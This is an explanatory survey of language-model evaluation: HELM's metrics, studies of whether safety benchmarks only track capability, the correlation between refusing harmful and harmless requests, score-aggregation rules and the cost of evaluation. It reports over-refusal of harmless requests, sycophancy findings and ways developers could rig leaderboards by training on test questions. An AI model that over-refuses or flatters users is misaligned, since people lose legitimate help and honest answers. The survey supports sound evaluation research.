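The risk of copying also grew with accuracy. text-davinci-002, the original GPT-3 and Anthropic's model reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word. Long copied passages were rare overall, but GPT-3 and Anthropic's model could reproduce parts of the opening pages of several Harry Potter books.

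Liang and colleagues also found that models with better fairness scores tended to mention men and women less evenly, with an average correlation above 0.5 between fairness and gender bias. They call this a clear and surprising trade-off, but it may be less surprising because the fairness score largely measures accuracy. If a story is mostly about men, a model that answers questions about it correctly will mention mostly men. The team raises a similar concern about summaries and suggests that future measures should separate bias in the source text from bias the model adds.

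Calibration was different because its relation to accuracy changed direction between tests. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated (correlation above 0.8), but on HellaSwag they had larger calibration errors (correlation above 0.85). The relation on one test could not be predicted from the other, even though the two tests are similar. The two most accurate models on HellaSwag had calibration errors of 0.286 and 0.341.

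Low confidence may be one reason more accurate models tended to have worse calibration. If a model is right 81.5% of the time but gives its answers an average confidence of 53%, its calibration error is at least 0.285. If accuracy rises while confidence stays low, the error grows. When the team tried three question formats on HellaSwag, the format that gave a model its highest accuracy also gave it the lowest calibration error. A user could therefore improve both by changing the prompt rather than the model.

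### Later tests of whether safety scores add information

HELM compared its metrics on models from 2022. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly whether benchmarks sold as tests of safety measure anything beyond general ability. If the benchmarks don't, a developer can build a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

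They first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and put the scores on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores, and they used it to measure general capability. Finally, they arranged the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability.

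| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, enough information | Answering questions about social groups | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, too little information | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
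| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were no more distinct from general capability than one ability test is from another. The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. The result for BBQ questions with too little information is in the same direction as HELM's 2022 finding, but Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as a low correlation, so the striking pattern among HELM's three models looks more like a weak tendency in this larger group.

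The paper suggests that scores on tests of a model's knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of its behavioral tendencies may not. It also warns against trusting this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments were often wrong about which benchmarks would be redundant.

A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. The models ranged from one with only half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time, and a wide range tends to raise correlations, as it did in HELM. Even a correlation of 81% leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained, so TruthfulQA could still separate two models of similar ability. But the correlation does undermine the claim that a better score is, by itself, evidence of work on safety.

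The study also supports HELM's choice of calibration metric. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found that a common measure closely related to HELM's calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score, another common measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

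Two hypothetical models answering yes-or-no questions show how calibration error differs from the Brier score. One is always 50% confident and right half the time, while the other is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so HELM's measure gives each an error of zero. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.0475. A column of Brier scores in HELM would mostly have repeated the accuracy column.

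Safety benchmarks can also duplicate each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined eight of them with 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which published the study in August 2026. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability together with the properties of each question:

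probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how sharply that probability rises as ability increases.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could account for the results. This part of the study used the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks in each group:

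- *Refusal strictness* covers three tests of refusing harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and a test about health.

The eight columns therefore held roughly three columns' worth of information. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so the second test added little information. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had almost no correlation (0.01), so one could not replace the other.

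Scores on the test with harmless requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 75%. Both average 77.5%, but a hospital whose staff ask about dangerous drug doses might strongly prefer the second. An evaluator who measured only refusals of harmful requests would rate the first model higher and miss that it refuses more harmless requests.

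The number of factors is less certain than the trade-off. One version of the statistical test supported two factors instead of three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between the two results. The factor names are also imprecise. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet its results resembled those of TruthfulQA. The truthfulness factor may also partly measure general ability again, since Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores largely follow capability. The two studies scored TruthfulQA differently, so this is only a possibility.

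Even a single leaderboard column can combine several properties. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a later leaderboard from the Stanford project. Three of its four datasets on refusing harmful requests were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94% across the 81 models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to study.

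The audit tested whether a single underlying ability could predict which HarmBench questions a model would pass. The lowest prediction error on held-out results was 0.322 with one ability, and it fell to 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model one ability score per benchmark, so it could not reveal such a split.

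The split matters because copyright questions make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 questions. A model that refuses every dangerous request but reproduces all the copyrighted text would score 75%, the same as a model that reproduces none of the text but complies with a third of the dangerous requests. Most people worried about safety would not consider these models equally safe.

### When another metric changes the choice

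Exceptions and trade-offs matter to a user only if they affect a decision. They often would not have affected a decision based on HELM's overall results, because text-davinci-002 led on accuracy, robustness and fairness. The extra metrics mattered more when models were nearly tied on a particular task.

Text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model nearly tied at the top of HellaSwag, but with the fairness alterations they scored 70.3% and about 66%. A buyer who expected users with varied dialects had a reason to prefer text-davinci-002, although a 4-point gap is near the smallest difference that 1,000 questions can establish. TNLG v2 also overtook Cohere's model, at 67.8%, but that lead is too small to mean much.

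Calibration gave a stronger reason to choose between models on RAFT, the collection of practical classification tasks. GPT-J and Cohere's largest model both had accuracies of at least 78%. The accurate models generally had calibration errors of around 0.2, but GPT-J's was 0.457. A company that planned to act on confident answers and send the rest to a person would have had good reason to avoid GPT-J. The difference wouldn't have mattered to a company that used every answer.

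On IMDB, nine models had accuracies of about 95%, including TNLG v2 with 530 billion parameters and AI21 Labs' J1-Large with only 7.5 billion, so the cost of running them was a natural way to choose among them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had described this situation, in which a ranking by accuracy doesn't show which model is better value. Liang and colleagues found no strong general trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across all 30 models, but within a single family, larger versions were consistently more accurate and more expensive to run.

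The robustness rankings on IMDB made small differences between models look large. GPT-NeoX was the second most accurate model, but fell out of the top ten when the evaluators altered the reviews. Many models' scores were so close that it fell this far after its score dropped by only 3.6 points, from 94.8% to 91.2%.

Sometimes the most useful second metric was another measure of the same property. Automatic scores for news summaries measured overlap with reference summaries, and models fine-tuned on the summarization datasets appeared to do well. But Bommasani and colleagues reported that human judges preferred summaries from prompted language models. The judges also rated these summaries above the references. A user who relied on the automatic scores could have picked the wrong kind of system, and data on robustness or toxicity would not have corrected the mistake.

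Adding scenarios could change which model a researcher would choose as much as adding metrics could. On RAFT, GLM scored 85.8%, compared with 66.7% for text-davinci-002, the model that led HELM overall, and 50.8% for Anthropic's model. On one RAFT task, deciding which papers belong in a systematic review, GLM scored 97.5% and text-davinci-002 scored 40.8%. A researcher choosing a model for that task would have had enough reason to avoid text-davinci-002 from accuracy alone.

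By late 2026, leading models scored so high on easy questions that average accuracy could hide most of the remaining differences. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

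Part of this drop is arithmetic, as with HELM's robustness scores. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The stricter score is still useful because it magnifies differences between models. The top five models were within about 2 points of each other on single attempts but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. A company that wants to automate a task without checking every result would care much more about consistency.

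The stricter score also helped identify the kind of failure. Each of the top five models succeeded on at least one attempt in every group, so they were capable of succeeding but did so unreliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. These figures don't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four tries.

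## Turning many scores into one ranking, 2022 to 2026

HELM's first results had up to 98 scores for each of 30 models, or almost 3,000 numbers. Liang and colleagues did not combine them into one overall score, because no single formula could suit everyone's priorities. They also recognized the main objection to publishing all the scores, that so many numbers can overload the reader. Single scores are still useful because people can understand and compare them quickly.

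Benchmark scores can be combined across scenarios or across metrics. Combining scenarios turns 16 accuracy scores into one accuracy ranking, while combining metrics makes accuracy, robustness and speed count toward the same result. HELM's leaderboard combined scenarios but kept metrics separate, so a model had one rank for accuracy and others for robustness and fairness. An earlier project had combined metrics but kept scenarios separate.

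### Letting users set the weights

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described a platform from Facebook AI and Stanford that ran uploaded models on its own computers and measured each model's performance (usually its F1 score), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued a year earlier that users should be able to set their own weights for such measures, and the platform let users do this.

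The metrics had different units, such as gigabytes and examples per second, so the team converted them all into points of performance:

Dynascore = sum over metrics of weight × (metric value / exchange rate)

The exchange rate is the amount of a metric that is worth one point of performance. If half a gigabyte of memory is worth one point, a model that saves a gigabyte earns two points. To estimate the rate, the team ranks the models by performance, divides the difference in memory between each model and the next one down by their difference in performance, ignores the sign, and averages the results. The team reasons that developers have been trading memory for performance at roughly this rate, so it is a fair first guess at what users would accept.

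By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest. Users can change the weights, and the site immediately re-ranks the models. In sentiment analysis, Google's T5 came third under the default weights. When a user moved weight to speed and memory, FastText replaced it in third place. FastText is a much simpler and faster system, and its F1 was 20 points lower than T5's.

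The default weights need to favor performance because a useless system can score well on the other metrics. A program that always gives the most common answer gets 100% for fairness and robustness on Dynaboard, since altering the input never changes its answer. Even with the default weights, this program ranked above FastText on sentiment, although its F1 was 17 points lower. HELM's robustness and fairness scores avoid this problem by counting only correct answers.

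The exchange rates can also depend heavily on a single model. On the question-answering leaderboard, the top two models had F1 scores of 76.25 and 76.07, but the second, ELECTRA-large, used 18 gigabytes more memory. This pair alone implies a rate of about 100 gigabytes per point, which raises the leaderboard average to about 16. Without ELECTRA-large, the average would be about 0.9, and the rates for the other metrics would fall too. Recalculating the scores with these lower rates moves a baseline that returns the whole passage (F1 of 6) above T5 (F1 of 29).

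Ma and colleagues acknowledge that exchange rates shift as models join, and they describe the defaults as a starting point for users to adjust. HELM needed to combine different tasks, which they chose not to do.

### Counting wins instead of points

HELM's accuracy column mixes several measures, and ten points of ROUGE-2 on a summary are not equivalent to ten points of exact match on a multiple-choice test. As Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, explain, HELM therefore adopted the mean win rate, which uses only the order of the models on each scenario:

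mean win rate = average over scenarios of (number of other models beaten / number of other models)

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take five tests. On each of three tests, A scores 80, B scores 78 and C scores 40. On each of the other two, A scores 60, B scores 70 and C scores 62.

| Model | Score on each of three tests | Score on each of two tests | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C | Mean score |
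|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 72 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 74.8 |
| C | 40 | 62 | 0.2 | – | 48.8 |

Suppose models A, B and C take five tests. A beats both rivals on three tests and neither on the other two, so its mean win rate is 0.6. B beats only C on the first three tests and both rivals on the other two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.7, and B leads. But if the evaluators remove C, which came last, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4.

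A beats B on three of the five tests, so it ranks higher when only those two are compared. The order reverses when C is on the leaderboard because B beats C on all five tests, while A beats C on only three.

The mean score doesn't have this problem, because a model's mean doesn't depend on any other model's scores. B leads A by 74.8 to 72 with or without C. But changing the units can change which model leads. If the evaluators record the last two tests as fractions, so that 60 becomes 0.6 and 70 becomes 0.7, A leads B by 48.2 to 47.1. Evaluators are unlikely to mix percentages and fractions like this, but averaging ROUGE-2 with exact match creates a milder version of the same problem.

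### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A cleverer way of counting wins would not fully solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to leaderboards by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tests and three models, no rule based only on the ranking from each test can guarantee all of the following:

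- *No dictator.* No single test settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tests.
- *Unanimity.* A model that beats another on every test ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test.
- *Universality.* The rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of test results.

Mean win rate breaks the independence condition, as the example with C shows. Comparing models two at a time, and placing the one that wins on more tests higher, satisfies the condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three tests rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Arrow's proof shows that every rule of this type has some such failure, including the voting rules that *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues,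 2022) had proposed as replacements for average scores.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the size of each score as well as the order. Zhang and Hardt point out that averages have a related weakness. If scores vary much more on one test than on the others, that test can largely decide the ranking, which is close to having a dictator.

The theorem also doesn't show how often real leaderboards fail. To find out, Zhang and Hardt studied 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate, including HELM's accuracy results for 67 models. They took the top fifth of the models on each benchmark and searched for the combination of lower-ranked models that would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved half the possible distance or more. Among 13 models, about a fifth of HELM's 67, half the possible distance is six places.

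They also tested seven benchmarks that rank by average score, by simulating the replacement of some correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a test but should leave their order the same. A benchmark's instability correlated with its diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies from test to test. The correlation was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. In the worst case, 54% of all pairs of models switched places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the most diverse benchmarks, compared with 11% on GLUE, where the order varies little between tests.

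If every test puts the models in the same order, any reasonable rule for combining the scores will keep that order, but one test would have been enough to find it. A benchmark like HELM deliberately covers different uses, so its ranking depends more on the choice of rule.

The size of the effect is less certain, because both experiments search for the worst case. The experiment on averages also allows one test to keep only 1% of its original answers while another keeps them all. This in effect gives one test a hundred times the weight of the other, which is not an irrelevant change. When each test had to keep at least 50%, the worst case on the Open LLM Leaderboard still reversed 13% of model pairs and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places.

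### HELM's return to averages

In 2025 the Stanford team ranked models by mean score on a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues report that the team dropped mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small changes in scores.

The example with A and B also illustrates the second reason. Without C, A leads because it wins three of the five tests, each by only 2 points. If B scored 81 instead of 78 on one of those three, it would win three tests and take the lead, though its mean score would rise by only 0.6 points. A 3-point change on a test of 1,000 questions can easily happen by chance, and other researchers later found that even HELM's top rank was unreliable.

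Stanford CRFM, the research center behind HELM, also reports mean scores in *HELM Arabic* (2025) and on its HELM Long Context leaderboard, which tests models on very long inputs. The leaderboard's five tests include multiple-choice questions about novels, scored by exact match, and summaries of novels, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference. Readers can also calculate mean win rates from the published scores, counting a tie as half a win.

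| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate among 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.70 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and mean win rate. GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and fifth by mean win rate, while Llama 4 Maverick is the reverse, partly because the tests are scored in different units. The best and worst models differ by 0.35 on one of the question-answering tests but by only 0.066 on summaries, so summaries have about a fifth as much influence on the mean as that test. Llama 4 Scout had the highest score on summaries but ranked eighth overall.

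Neither ranking is reliable below first place, because each test had only 100 questions and the mean scores from second to fifth place are within 0.011 of each other. The switch to averages meant that HELM's rankings no longer depended on which models were included, but it brought back the problem that had led the team to use win rates.

### How easily a developer could rig each rule

In May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues also examined how well each rule resists cheating. They imagined a developer who trains a model on the questions from some of a benchmark's tests, and calculated the fewest tests the developer would need to reach first place. They did this for every model in HELM's MMLU results, treating the 57 subjects as separate tests, and for every model in the Open LLM Leaderboard's results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult reasoning tasks.

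Besides the mean and mean win rate, the median score and pairwise majority were tried. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tests.

| Rule | Tests a typical model needs, MMLU (22 models) | Tests a typical model needs, BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
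| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest to rig on both leaderboards, because it ignores how much a model wins by. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 subjects, or 570 points in total. If models are ranked by mean score, it can make up the deficit by raising its score from 43 to 100 on ten subjects. Mean win rate gives a perfect score on those subjects no more credit than narrowly beating every rival, so rigging the ranking requires gains on many more subjects.

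The calculation assumes that training on a test always produces a perfect score, never lowers the model's scores on other tests, and leaves rivals' scores unchanged. In practice, a developer who cheated this way would probably need more tests than the table shows, so the comparison between rules is more informative than the individual numbers.

Strong models also matter more than the typical one, since a developer is more likely to cheat when first place is within reach. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead under the mean after training on at most five subjects, compared with one (5%) under mean win rate. Both counts include the existing leader, which doesn't need to cheat, so two challengers could win this way under the mean and none under mean win rate. This agrees with the main result, but the evidence is weak. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority did slightly better by this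 measure, at 0.33% compared with 0.49% for mean win rate.

The researchers also proved that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they computed exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software.

They acknowledge that mean win rate depends on the set of models, but they do not treat this as a way to cheat, which it could be. In the earlier example, B's developer could take first place from A by releasing C, without training on any test questions. This would be easier on a leaderboard that accepts models from anyone than on HELM, where the Stanford team chose which models to include.

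### When several metrics give a consistent order

Pairwise majority avoids the dependence on other models, but it can produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, February 2026) examined how often this happens when the votes come from different metrics on the same test. The study used HELM's MMLU results again, with six metrics for each subject. Four were slightly different versions of exact match, and the other two were response time and output length.

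A cycle appears in the results for formal logic. Lower is better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

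Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics removes the cycles, but it again lets an irrelevant model change the order of the others. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved Claude down to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

These counts show that the failures are possible in most subjects, but not that they are common. The researchers were searching for examples, and some of the ones they found depend on a metric that few people would care about. The correct output on MMLU is a single letter, so the difference between 1 and 2 bytes in the formal logic results is trivial, yet it counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 16 percentage points in accuracy over Qwen1.5.

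Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real metrics follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three patterns that guarantee a consistent order under pairwise majority. The first two require an odd number of metrics:

- *Single-peaked.* It is possible to arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one best point, with models ranking lower the further they are from it in either direction.
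- *Group-separable.* Any set of models splits into two groups such that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though not necessarily the same one.
- *Distance-restricted.* No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

Metrics can rank different models first and still be single-peaked. On questions about human aging, a later version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an earlier GPT-4 gave the shortest output. All three metrics are single-peaked when the earlier GPT-4 is in the middle of the line. That model also beats each of the other two on two of the three metrics.

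The main experiment combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and tested each combination on all 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held for every subject. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 93.65% of the individual cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

The choice of metrics explains much of this success. The order was consistent in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, and in 99.94% with two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric. But two nearly identical accuracy metrics will usually form a majority against the efficiency metric, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. HELM's seven metrics would cause the same problem, because accuracy, robustness and fairness agreed so closely that one underlying property would be counted three times.

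Most of the sets were also small, with three to five models in each of the 60 random ones. The patterns became rarer as sets grew, so a consistent order for five models is weak evidence that a leaderboard with 50 would have one.

*Beyond Arrow* gives practical advice that works without a complete ranking. If the comparisons contain a cycle, evaluators can check whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking and 21 more had a clear winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. A winner or a shortlist would suit many HELM users, who need to choose a model and have little use for the exact order of the others.

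### What a reader gives up

A mean score doesn't show which tests determined it. A model can make up for failing at one task by excelling at another, and a test on which scores barely vary has almost no effect on the ranking. Someone who mainly wants a model to write summaries would learn little about how well it does so from its mean score on HELM Long Context.

Mean win rate doesn't show how large the gaps between models are. A model that beats every rival by half a point on every test gets the same 1.0 as one that beats them all by 30 points. The score also depends on which models are compared. A model with a mean win rate of 0.9 in one release can fall to 0.6 in the next because stronger models were added, even if its own answers are identical. Readers therefore can't use mean win rates from different releases to measure progress.

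Personal weights let readers fit the ranking to their needs, but the result is no longer a common standard. Two companies with different weights can't compare their rankings directly, and a developer can look for weights that put its own model first. Dynaboard's default exchange rates are an unreliable guide for readers who don't know what weights to choose.

The full matrix keeps all this information and lets readers calculate any of the other rankings themselves, but it doesn't provide an overall judgment of which model is better. A hospital comparing two models would still have to decide whether better calibration outweighs lower accuracy, and a reader without time for thousands of numbers may look only at the accuracy column.

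## What a broad evaluation costs and how the cost was cut, 2022 to 2026

For HELM's first report, Liang and colleagues did 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario under one set of conditions. They sent the models 17.4 million queries, totaling 12.2 billion tokens. They put the fees for commercial services at $38,001 and the computing time for open models at about 19,500 GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models, running for an hour.

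The average run therefore took about 3,500 queries, and the average query used about 700 tokens. Queries were long partly because most prompts repeated the same five solved examples. If each example is as long as the test question, five-sixths of the prompt is text the model has already processed many times.

### What the first bill included

The cost of testing a model depended much more on its price than on the amount of text.

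| Model | Tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 327 | $10,926 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 467 | $9,337 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | 422 | $8,440 |
| Cohere's largest model | 398 | $1,743 |
| ada (OpenAI) | 423 | $169 |
| BLOOM | 581 | 4,200 GPU hours |
| GPT-NeoX | 599 | 540 GPU hours |

OpenAI's davinci cost 50 times as much as its smallest model, ada, for almost the same number of tokens. The three most expensive models accounted for about two-thirds of the fees listed for individual models.

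Those individual fees add up to $43,230, which is $5,229 more than the stated total. The difference is exactly three times $1,743, the fee listed for each of Cohere's four models, so the total may include that fee only once. Stanford paid neither amount, because the companies gave the team free credits. The bill lists no price for the three private models, which received about 12% of the queries.

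Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the whole cost at roughly $100,000, including computing time. This is probably too high, because it implies about $3 per GPU hour, while the same article assumes $2.50 for the H100, a much newer chip than the ones HELM used.

Calibration, bias and toxicity add almost nothing to the bill, because the evaluators calculate them from the same answers and probabilities as accuracy.

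Measuring robustness and fairness costs more because the model has to answer altered copies of each question. With one altered copy for each metric, 1,000 questions become 3,000 queries, and repeating the test with three sets of solved examples makes 9,000. Most of HELM's runs were smaller. The accuracy, robustness and fairness scores agreed closely, so much of the extra spending confirmed what accuracy had already shown, but it also exposed a few serious failures.

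The task format can also add queries. Multiple-choice questions need one query per option when evaluators present the options separately. Information retrieval needs one query per passage, an approach that Liang and colleagues call computationally intensive and include only as a proof of concept.

The largest cost was probably labor, which the bill leaves out. Fifty people contributed to HELM over a year, though some gave only general guidance or added a single dataset. If the average contributor spent even a tenth of the year on it, the total would be five years of skilled work, which would normally cost far more than $38,001. The bill also leaves out the crowdworkers who judged summaries and disinformation.

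### Fewer questions or fewer scenarios

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM asked how much of this work was needed to produce HELM's rankings. They used published HELM results for 37 models, so they could test versions of the benchmark that required less computation without running any model again.

Their measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), estimates how well a result would hold up under a different but equally reasonable choice. To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16 core scenarios, allowing repeats, so some scenarios counted more than once and others dropped out. They ranked the models again, compared the new ranking with the original, and repeated the process 1,000 times. They tested the choice of questions in the same way.

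DIoR = lower end of the 95% confidence interval for similarity(original result, result under another choice)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, so a high DIoR means the result hardly depends on the choice. For full rankings, similarity is based on how many pairs of models swap order.

The choice of questions had little effect on the full ranking, and a tenth of the questions gave nearly the same order. The choice of scenarios had a large effect, so dropping whole datasets, though common, was the wrong way to save money.

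Arithmetic helps explain the difference. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 4 percentage points. The average over 16 such scenarios has a standard error of 1 point. But a model's accuracy can differ by tens of points between scenarios, and asking more questions in each scenario doesn't reduce that variation. HELM ranked models by mean win rate at the time, not average accuracy, but the same reasoning applies.

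Even the full benchmark could not reliably identify the best model. The top two models changed places 22% of the time under a different choice of datasets. Perlitz and colleagues repeated this test after removing the leader, up to five times, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually close pair. The rate fell to 14% when they counted each of HELM's 40 core datasets separately instead of first grouping them into 16 scenarios.

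Separating the datasets also changes what the ranking measures, because a scenario with several datasets gets more weight. Perlitz and colleagues defend the change by showing that model rankings were no more similar between datasets in the same scenario than between datasets in different ones. This weakens the case for HELM's grouping, but someone who cares equally about 16 uses might still accept a less stable ranking that weights them equally.

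The random draws only reweight HELM's own scenarios, so they can't show what would happen with new ones. They also assume that other scenarios would have been equally valid, so a company whose work matches HELM's scenarios has less reason to worry about the instability.

### Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues used these findings to design Flash-HELM, which uses more questions to test models that seem likely to rank near the top. It starts with 20 questions per scenario and can move up to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. After each stage, the evaluators look at the model's estimated rank and the likely error in it, and check whether the estimate is as precise as they need.

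If a rank based on 20 questions is accurate to within four places, a model that comes 30th is very unlikely to belong in the top 20, so the evaluators can stop testing it. A model that comes 12th might really be 8th, so they continue with 50 questions.

Stopping after 20 questions per scenario reduced the computation by up to 200 times, since HELM's core scenarios had about 65,000 questions in total, or roughly 4,000 each. The researchers tested the method on seven models not used in designing it, and the ranks it gave them stayed within the intended margins of HELM's ranks.

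The largest savings apply only to weak models, because evaluators have to run the full test on any model that might be the best. Developers who test many early versions of a model could still save a great deal, but a public leaderboard that mainly adds leading models would save much less.

A rank based on only a few questions also leaves out much of what HELM was meant to measure. If 1% of a model's outputs on a scenario are toxic, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none. Twenty questions are also too few to show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. A rank doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use either, since even the best of 40 models may fail too often.

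Even for ranking, weak models sometimes need careful tests. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) object that Flash-HELM tests them less thoroughly even though they can matter for safety. A small, inaccurate model may still have many users, and knowing that it ranks below 20th is little help in judging the harm it could do.

### Adjusting scores for difficult questions

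Truong and colleagues, including HELM's lead author Percy Liang, worked on a different problem with small samples. If two models answer different questions, the one with the higher average may just have had easier questions. This can happen when hospitals, for example, are unable to share patient data and each has to test models on its own records.

The researchers used the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula used in the study of eight safety benchmarks. It sets the discrimination parameter to 1 for every question, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the language model's ability and the question's difficulty.

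A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 0, but only a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. Scores of 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one could therefore reflect the same ability. An evaluator who knows each question's difficulty can adjust for it.

Estimating that difficulty is normally expensive because many models have to answer every question first. Truong and colleagues instead trained a model to predict difficulty from the question's text. They call this "amortized" calibration because the cost of training the predictor is spread over all later questions. (Calibration here means estimating question difficulty, not checking a model's confidence.)

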